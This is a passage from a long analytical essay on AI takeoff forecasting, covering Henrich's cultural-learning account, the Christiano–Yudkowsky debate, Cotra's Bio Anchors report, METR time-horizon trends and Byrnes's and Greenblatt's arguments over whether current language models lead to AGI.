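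In the best-known experiment on this question, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half and to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following somebody's gaze or copying a solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds by a similar amount.

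| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tests, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which later help children acquire most of their other abilities.

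The equal physical scores are weaker evidence than they look. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Guessing could also earn points on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only 33 percent of the social ones, which makes a real difference in physical understanding harder to detect. The children did better on three of the four tests of cause and effect, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may instead have a special ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would be more general and closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

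History, however, shows that people with essentially the same kind of brain can differ greatly in power. An article on Henrich's work from the research organisation CIFAR recounts how the explorer John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped them off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Inuit had long lived in that region with knowledge that Franklin's men lacked. Henrich told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich*, that the Inuit had spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds and bows, displacing an earlier people, the Dorset, who had no bows. The Dorset had probably once had better technology, but lost some of it as their groups spread out and lost contact.

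### A threshold for culture

If Henrich is right, most of the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees comes from thousands of generations of accumulated discoveries, so the gap is poor evidence for a reasoning ability that makes a single mind enormously powerful. But his theory also includes a threshold, which he and Patel discuss as a start-up problem. A larger brain uses a lot of energy, and when there is little to learn from others, an animal does better to use its brain to solve problems alone. Little knowledge then accumulates, so there is still little to learn. Henrich thinks our ancestors got past this because they already had large brains and free hands, lived in big groups, and faced a climate that changed fast enough to make learning from others worthwhile.

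A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation keeps 90 percent of what the last one knew, makes one discovery from scratch, and adds further discoveries equal to 5 percent of existing knowledge. Knowledge levels off at 20 discoveries, where the losses equal the gains. If each generation instead keeps 97 percent, the gains always exceed the losses, so knowledge keeps growing. As in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction, a small change in one number determines whether growth stops or continues.

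But crossing this threshold needn't produce a sudden jump. Above it, knowledge keeps growing, eventually by about 2 percent a generation, so it doubles every 35 generations. With 25-year human generations, that takes almost 900 years. The same process would take five weeks in a population of AI systems that learned, shared and retained as much in a day as humans do in a generation. Whether growth above the threshold seems abrupt therefore depends on the speed of learning and copying.

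Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a cycle in which growing cultural knowledge favoured human brains that could absorb it, and those brains then produced more culture. Over roughly 2 million years of this cycle, the brain gained about 56 billion neurons. AI developers don't have to wait for genes to change, so they could complete a similar cycle much faster.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, argues that human abilities leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Animals inherit their parents' genes but almost nothing their parents learned, so culture gave our ancestors a second, much faster way to pass on improvements. AI developers have never had this restriction. They can copy a trained network exactly, and they train language models on an enormous written record of human culture from the start. Pope concludes that AI can't make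 the particular leap humans made when they first began to accumulate knowledge.

AI could still make a related jump. Copies of an AI that continually pooled everything they learned would accumulate knowledge far faster than any human society. Scott Alexander makes this argument in an interview with Patel about *AI 2027*. He thinks Henrich's stories of stranded explorers understate what intelligence can do, because they compare newcomers with people whose ancestors had a 50,000-year head start. A team of modern botanists sent to Australia would not need 50,000 years to learn which plants were safe to eat. A superintelligence would also start out ignorant, but it could learn more from each example and spread the work over hundreds of thousands of copies.

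Patel objected that compressing centuries of trial and error into a few years is a lot to expect of superintelligence. Alexander replied that even if AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors within five years, people looking back would see that it had tested designs and improved them step by step, as humans do.

Cultural learning therefore weakens the evolutionary argument for a jump inside a single mind, and replaces it with an argument about groups of minds that learn from each other. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in a 2013 paper, where he asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually smarter and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge. The larger the one-time gain, the less we can infer from the gap about what a better brain can do alone.

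### AI as another product

Christiano prefers to compare AI to an industry in which many firms spend heavily on the same technology, use up the easy improvements and sell crude versions before good ones. He argues that if somebody could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody else would have found it worthwhile to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

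He attributed the main apparent exception in AI, AlphaGo, to a sudden increase in investment. Individual programmers had written most of the best Go programs before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Even so, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to reach trillions before AI became extremely powerful, which would make it very hard for a single project to get far ahead. He accepted that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

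Ngo adds a reason to expect the economic value of AI to rise smoothly. An animal has to be able to do everything its survival requires, but an AI can be useful while people do the parts of a job it can't. A system that drafts contracts well but checks them badly still helps a lawyer who does the checking. AI can therefore earn money and attract investment long before it can do whole jobs without human help.

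The technology precedent doesn't guarantee that competitors will stay close together. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked why Nvidia could charge about ten times what its chips cost to make if competition worked as Christiano described. Christiano guessed that Nvidia's lead wouldn't last, but admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete with it more aggressively. Even a lasting lead isn't a jump in progress, since a company can stay ahead while its products improve gradually.

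Yudkowsky objects that Christiano, in his essay, treats competitive manufacturing as the obvious comparison without arguing for it, then dismisses each abrupt case as belonging to the wrong class. Someone could write the opposite essay, taking fast takeoff as the default and explaining why each argument for slow takeoff might fail. Yudkowsky's own list of abrupt cases includes fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaFold 2.

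These cases show that technology can jump, but not how often, because Yudkowsky picked them for having jumped. His more important claim is that an AI with general intelligence, unlike other products such as batteries, could help design its successor. Its makers could also give it a hundred times as much hardware or run its thoughts thousands of times faster, neither of which anyone can do to a human brain. The effort available for improving the AI could then exceed the effort that produced it.

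Christiano agrees that AI will speed up AI research, but he expects it to help only a little at first. Someone could therefore accept that AI is a very unusual product and still expect crude versions of its unusual abilities to appear before powerful ones.

### Choosing a precedent by its causes

Counting similarities won't settle which precedent is better. AGI resembles a brain because it thinks and a car because companies sell it, and anyone can extend either list. A better test is whether the cause of smooth or abrupt progress in the earlier case is also present in AI. Four features of the process matter most:

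| | Human evolution | Ordinary technology | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it rewards** | Surviving offspring | Usefulness to buyers | Usefulness to buyers, partly through indirect training goals |
| **Who or what finds improvements** | Mutation and selection | Engineers who understand most of the parts | Researchers choose a method, and training finds the details |
| **How improvements spread** | Through genes, then also through culture | Through publications, products and staff | In the same ways, and by exact copying |
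| **Whether the product speeds up the process** | Yes, once culture accumulates | Usually only a little | Already to some extent, and potentially far more |

AI is closer to ordinary technology in that its developers select for usefulness, the feature that matters most to Christiano's argument. But training finds the details without anyone designing them one by one, which is closer to how evolution works. AI could also come to speed up its own progress, as human culture has, though with much faster copying.

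A forecaster can also look for a narrower class of precedents with a shared cause. Ngo suggests fields in which some essential resource became exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing. In AI, growing computing power could either fill the gaps between discoveries or magnify the effect of a late one. Ngo guessed that AI had moved towards the second situation, and the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs supports that guess. However, a narrower class has fewer members, and requiring a perfect match would leave AI as the only one.

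Human evolution is strong evidence that minds can become vastly more powerful without becoming vastly more complicated, but it shows little about how developers would achieve this or how long they would take. The history of technology shows a good deal about how competing firms behave, though none of its products could do their makers' research for them. AI companies have so far followed the technology precedent, selling weak general systems for years and using the proceeds to improve them. This is a good reason to expect the next system to be modestly better than the last, but it becomes a weaker reason once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

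## Extending trends or modelling mechanisms

AI companies will keep producing slightly better systems for as long as the causes of their past progress last, and forecasters disagree about how to judge whether those causes will last. *Trend extrapolation* extends a measured curve without modelling what produces it, while a *mechanistic model* derives the forecast from an account of the causes.

Suppose a dish holds a million bacteria and their number doubles every hour. After ten hours there are about a billion. Someone who has only counted them will correctly forecast two billion an hour later, but the same method gives a trillion after twenty hours. A biologist who knows that the dish contains enough sugar for only 50 billion bacteria expects growth to stop during the sixteenth hour. The biologist can foresee a break that can't be predicted from the counts alone, but may be wrong about when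 it comes. If the bacteria can also digest the jelly they sit on, and it feeds ten times as many as the sugar does, growth will last more than three hours longer than the biologist expects, and the first ten hours of counts would not reveal the mistake.

Extrapolating a trend assumes only that whatever produced it will keep operating. It should work well over short periods, and in fields where nobody understands the causes in detail. A mechanistic model should do better when one of the causes is about to change and somebody has measured it. The two methods don't correspond exactly to the two camps, since Christiano's argument that competing developers leave few easy gains is a claim about mechanisms.

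### Old theories and new ones

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that new theories are far too easy to invent. He thought people should first test them on familiar cases, where they know enough to see quickly whether a theory works, before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky had explained the intelligence explosion in terms such as "optimization power" and "recursion", which nobody had used to forecast anything else. Hanson preferred the economics of growth and innovation because researchers had already tested it on many industries.

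Yudkowsky replied that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. One of his examples was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The engineers who produced that trend had brains that ran at a constant speed. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, he saw no reason to expect the doublings to keep the same pace. He had the same doubt about Hanson's economics.

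Hanson's rule protects against theories made up to fit a conclusion, but it would also exclude a correct theory of something new. Yudkowsky called his own method the "weak inside view". He thought reasoning from causes could support rough conclusions, such as that progress would speed up sharply, but not exact dates or growth rates. Forecasts this rough are hard to check, as Christiano complained.

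In computer Go, a long trend broke because its causes changed. In a 2021 exchange, Christiano estimated that programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go), or 200 rating points, a year from 1980 to 2015. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at that rate but took about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero had arrived ten years early, which he attributed to DeepMind's sudden investment. If he was right, a forecaster who knew about the investment might have foreseen the break, but not from the ratings alone.

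### The biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called *Bio Anchors*, is the best-known attempt to forecast advanced AI from a mechanistic model. It was about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then estimated how quickly that requirement would fall and how quickly the computing power developers could afford would grow.

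Cotra based her first estimate on six comparisons with biology, or anchors. The lowest is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, about 10²⁴ operations (about 10¹⁵ per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or some 30 years). The highest is all the computation performed by our ancestors' nervous systems since animals first had neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three others assume a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, and differ in how much experience the network needs to learn each lesson. The last starts from the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors, and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all six were too low.

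The second part of the model extrapolated trends. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually double every two years. Together these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings a year, so a requirement a thousand times higher delays the result by less than eight years. Anchors 17 orders of magnitude apart could therefore still produce a usable forecast, with a median of about 2050.

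Yudkowsky answered in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main objection was that brains, evolution and AI training use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much another needs. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that matching a brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not yet exist. Yudkowsky also argued that the amount of computation required depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and that assuming it halves at a steady rate is a poor way to represent them. He also noted that forecasters tend to put advanced AI about thirty years after the time of writing, as Cotra's report did. He expected advanced AI before 2050 but declined to offer his own distribution in place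 of Cotra's.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was still useful because its dates were more likely to be too late than too early. Someone who thought advanced AI was centuries away would have to explain why even such cautious assumptions gave dates that were too early. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median estimate to about 2040.

One of her trends has turned out to be much too slow. Putting Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months into her model raises the total from 1.3 doublings a year to 2.4, so a thousandfold difference takes about four years instead of eight. Much of that progress depended on companies training ever larger models, so the faster rate may not hold if their spending stops growing. The error was in the part of the model that looked easiest to measure, and nobody has been able to test the anchors, which were the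 part Yudkowsky attacked.

Yudkowsky's criticism was partly right. Better methods did make the forecast too late, as he had suggested they might. But they arrived through years of larger training runs and visible improvements, which someone could have tracked by updating the halving time in the numerical model. Yudkowsky avoided this particular mistake by refusing to give such a model, but that left him with no comparable forecast to correct.

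### How well trends have forecast technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy and colleagues tested trend extrapolation on cost and production data for 62 technologies other than AI, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They used six formulas to make forecasts from the data available up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, which an aeronautical engineer proposed in 1936. It states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost rising by about 0.025 for each additional year.

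The two laws did equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years, a 20 percent fall in cost for each doubling is the same forecast as a 20 percent fall every three years. The forecasts differ only when production stops growing, because costs then level off under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's law. AI forecasters face the same choice. If companies stopped buying more chips, someone who plots AI progress against time would expect it to continue, while someone who plots it against computing power would expect it to slow. As long as computing power grows steadily, both can forecast well for years, so their track records would not show which of them is right.

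Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, and tested the model on 66 technologies. In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where σ is the typical size of a year's random change, *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast reaches, and *m* is how many years of data went into it. The first term is future luck. The second comes from having misjudged the drift, and grows faster. With σ at 0.15 and ten years of data, a typical error is about 17 percent after one year and a factor of two after ten. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors followed the predicted distribution well once they allowed for random changes that carry over from one year to the next.

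*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared forecasts from such curves and from experts with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The curves generally did better, and the experts tended to give ranges that were too narrow. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. The comparison is good evidence against trusting an expert's general impression over a fitted curve, but weaker evidence against an explicit model of causes, which the experts did not have to provide.

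These studies are also biased in favour of trends. A technology enters the database only if somebody consistently recorded its cost for many years, which is less likely for a product that changed beyond recognition.

### METR's time horizons

For AI, the trend that people argue about most is the growth of METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. Skilled people first attempted the tasks, which ran from one second to 16 hours. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve of this form:

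*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds two-thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and one-third of the time on tasks twice as long. It is at least 80 percent reliable only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon or shorter.

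Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. They also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to about four months in 2024, though they had data from only a few models for that period.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows it. The 50 percent success rate is also an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

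Work outside the test is usually less tidy than the tasks in it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, where horizons also grew exponentially but from very different starting points. METR (2026) also pointed out that every task in its suite is self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months requires collaboration. The tests could not show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years or would need a manager's attention throughout.

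Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark-based horizons and horizons on internal work is enormous. Naam converted models' scores on a general index of benchmarks into METR horizons. At 80 percent reliability, the best models of 1 September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own research work. Comparing the same models on both sides reduced the ratio to 33.

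Part of that gap may come from requests that no AI or person could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. The 26.7-hour figure is also converted from other tests. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, since a horizon that is always 33 times too long still doubles in the same amount of time. More damagingly, Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than in the forecasts between June and October. Four months is a short record, but if the difference in growth lasts, METR's curve will be a poor guide to when AI can run a research project.

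### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models were finishing most of METR's tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which reported new results focused on abilities that matter for AI research. They added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that were more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

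The exponential growth has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and a horizon of about one human working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. After three years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 30.

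The models did worse where success depends on judgment. In one test they designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs but considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success, works best when a computer can check an answer within seconds or minutes. A research direction may take months to prove good or bad, so there are far fewer results to learn from.

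Whether this weakness in judgment will last matters more to the takeoff debate than the exact doubling time. If judgment is improving, but more slowly than other skills, the trend for checkable tasks will stay ahead of AI's effect on research by a fairly steady margin. If judgment needs a different kind of training, the horizon could reach months while people still choose every project. Two tests from the same date can't show which is happening, because measuring a trend requires results from at least two dates.

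The time estimates are another limit. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the other 26 had estimated times. Paying several experts to attempt a task costs more when the task is longer, so the part of the curve that matters most now has the least human data.

Uncertainty in the human times may not matter much for the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave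 the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

### Curve, scale and window

Extrapolation also depends on theory, because the forecaster has to choose a curve, a scale and a stretch of past data. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR's choice is reasonable for a short forecast, but using an exponential for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that nothing needed for growth will run out.

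The doubling time has since fallen by about half. A hyperbola would produce this, but so would a single change from one exponential to a steeper one, perhaps because of reasoning models. The two curves differ greatly within three years. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows about a thousandfold in that time, from a working week to about twenty working years. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite at the end of the three years. Only a view about causes, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research, can justify choosing the second curve over the first.

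METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where going from three minutes to thirty counts the same as going from thirty minutes to five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years. It can't explain the growth since then, because the best models were already well past 30 minutes.

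The post *How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the straight line follows almost automatically from how METR fits its curve. This is partly right. If a suite has ten tasks for each doubling of length, a model that solves ten more tasks will have about twice the horizon, so steady growth in the number of solved tasks appears as exponential growth in hours. Developers also work on the kinds of tasks that METR tests. But the line still depends on new models solving more tasks, and it would have gone flat if they had stopped improving in 2024.

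The window had the largest effect of the three. METR's January release gives doubling times for three starting dates. The table applies each doubling time for a year, starting from the horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
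| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, which gives the slightly lower figure of 3.3-fold. A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle window came closest, though METR had changed the tasks by then. That change also affected the estimated doubling time since 2023, which was 165 days on the previous suite and 131 on the new one.

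Fitting a trend to a long window of data assumes that AI progress has had the same causes since 2019, while using a short window assumes that something changed recently and that the new cause will last. A short window also gives noisier results. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a three-year forecast from two years of data has a typical error about 29 percent larger, on a logarithmic scale, than one from six years of data.

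Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. As in 2020, she had expected progress to be closer to its older, slower rate than it was.

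### Trends by default

A natural compromise is to extend trends by default and use models of the underlying mechanisms to predict when they will break. How well this works depends on how often such predictions are right, and recent predictions of both speedups and slowdowns in AI have often been wrong.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. That might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had one of a little over two hours by METR's estimate at the time. Progress had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

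The post *METR Time Horizons* used the same mechanism to predict a slowdown. A company that uses 1 percent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold and still have plenty left, but one that uses half can at most double it. The post therefore forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, though the forecast covers another year.

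In both cases the forecasters had the right idea about what was driving progress, but had trouble predicting how large its effect would be and when it would come. This suggests a more modest use for mechanisms, as a guide to which period's trend to extend. Someone who thought reinforcement learning had changed how models improve had a good reason to prefer recent data, and would have forecast 2026 better than someone who averaged over everything since 2019. Measuring the cause directly should help more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts when METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. That estimate is better evidence than an argument that AI ought to be speeding up the work.

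Hanson could accept most of this, since it requires a new mechanism to succeed on small, early predictions. Yudkowsky would object that the compromise is designed to miss the one event he cares about. If a trend has a 5 percent chance of breaking each year, a forecaster who always extends it will be right 19 years out of 20 and score well, but will never give a warning. The remedy is to forecast the probability of a break each year. But nobody has a good way to estimate that probability for something that has never happened, and each camp bases its estimate on what it already believes about intelligence.

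The compromise also works only for the kinds of AI that the trend already measures. METR's horizons describe successive commercial language models trained in broadly similar ways. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, which would not appear in METR's data until somebody built it, so he could accept every doubling METR has measured and still expect a jump.

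## Whether current systems are on the path to AGI

Byrnes doesn't think large language models will turn into AGI. If they do, progress toward AGI is already visible, because companies sell each new model and outsiders measure it, and the camps need only argue about how fast that progress will become. If AGI requires a different kind of algorithm, today's trends track a different technology and can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

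The case for a jump needs both a new algorithm and a reason to think that algorithm would become powerful quickly. Someone who expects another kind of AI to replace language models, but thinks its first versions will be slow, expensive and rather bad for several years, still expects continuous progress.

### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in 2025, Byrnes offers both. His argument goes roughly like this:

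1. Most of human intelligence comes from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The algorithm is much the same throughout.
2. This algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.
3. Nobody knows how it works yet, but somebody will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar.
4. An AI built on it will need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip could run it at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch.
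5. Very little research separates the first version that looks impressive from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.
6. A small team could therefore go from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one in days, weeks or months.

The fourth step depends heavily on how much computation a brain does. Cotra's lifetime anchor was about 10²⁴ operations. An H100, a chip common in AI research, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one would need about 30 years to do that many and 32 would need about a year. If the brain does only a tenth as much, 32 chips would need about five weeks. The largest companies own far more than 32 of these chips.

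Byrnes supports the fifth step by pointing out that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A model that understands little can still produce a passable letter. An AI that learned without imitating people would be of little use until it could work things out for itself, and by then it would have most of what superintelligence requires. AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in three days without human games, is a small example. But an AI learning chemistry or business could not practise against itself as a Go program can, so it might stay weak for much longer.

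The argument also depends heavily on the estimate of 30 person-years. A hundred researchers could do that much work in under four months if it divided evenly among them. If the true figure were 30,000 person-years, the same hundred people would need 300 years, and the first company to finish would be one that could hire thousands or use AI to do the work. Nobody has built the algorithm, so there is no record to base the estimate on.

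On 4 December 2026, two weeks after news broke that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes repeated in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He copied the passage from the previous year's review with minor updates, and wrote that the danger he works on has been the same since 2019.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes's 2025 essay by estimating how likely the scenario was. He gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He said he might raise the estimate slightly out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

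Greenblatt thought events had counted against the scenario in which AI takes off suddenly from a basement, though he did not think they had refuted it. That scenario implies almost nothing about how much money earlier AI systems will attract, and Yudkowsky at least had expected little economic effect before the takeoff. The continuity view implies enormous early investment, which occurred. Greenblatt judged that this evidence favored continuity by about two to one.

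Halving the odds of the sudden scenario should lower a 50 percent estimate to 33 percent, but a 90 percent estimate only to 82 percent. Greenblatt himself said the update makes little difference to anyone who was very confident. Byrnes could also reply that investors have funded language models, and that their enthusiasm for these has no bearing on how an undiscovered algorithm will behave.

Greenblatt's other reasons address that reply better. He expects any new kind of AI to appear first among people with a lot of computing power, and expects a poor version before a good one, as with most technology. He said his belief in a gradual takeoff did not depend much on language models reaching AGI. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thought there was about a 65 percent chance that language models would basically scale up to it, or to doing all AI research. He thought there was only about a 30 percent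 chance that superintelligence would come mainly from scaling them up.

He also gave a 10 percent chance that, before AI could do all AI research, a smaller surprise such as a new approach or a large discovery would bring at least two years' worth of progress at once. He estimated that this much progress would be roughly a 400-fold gain in effective computing power. He thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate this possibility, so his disagreement with Byrnes is partly about how extreme a jump to prepare for.

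### Where language models might lead

People who expect language models to matter more than Byrnes does hold at least three different views:

| View | What becomes AGI | What today's curves measure |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | A larger or better-trained language model | The approach to AGI itself |
| Current methods need additions | A language model with some new ability, such as learning from experience | Everything except the missing ability |
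| Language models will discover their successors | A new kind of AI that language models invent | Progress towards the discovery, but not the power of what they discover |
| Byrnes's view | A brain-like AI | Very little |

Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought of language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He complained that many of them would agree, if asked, that AI methods might change in important ways first, but answered every other question about the future as if no such change were coming.

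### Continual learning

The addition researchers mention most often is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can read notes about its earlier work, but it doesn't gain skill from doing the work the way a new employee does.

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said AI might become extremely good at everything people turn into a test but still do less well at real work, because nobody had solved continual learning or got AI to generalise well enough. He thought this unlikely, since reinforcement learning already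 produces some generalisation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said people greet each new model as AGI and then find after a month or so that it feels dumb. He said it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability. This counts against the idea that high scores on current benchmarks already amount to AGI, but it can't show whether the missing ability needs a new method or just a better-trained model.

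Continual learning could matter a great deal for long tasks. Suppose an AI always makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of steps. It finishes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, and longer tasks even less often. A worker who starts with the same error rate but learns fast enough to halve it every 50 steps has about a 37 percent chance of finishing even an extremely long task. If the rate halves only every 500 steps, that chance is about one in 23,000.

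An AI's speed of learning could improve gradually while its ability to finish very long projects went from almost nothing to fairly good. That would look like a jump to an employer and like steady progress to somebody measuring how fast the AI learns. One commenter on Byrnes's essay expected this combination, with AI's memory and continual learning starting out poor and gradually improving. The commenter also thought demand for human labor might fall abruptly at the end. If a job costs $100 when a person does it and $20 when a person only checks the AI's work, better AI brings the cost down towards $20, and the cost then drops to almost nothing once nobody needs to check.

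### Language models that discover their successors

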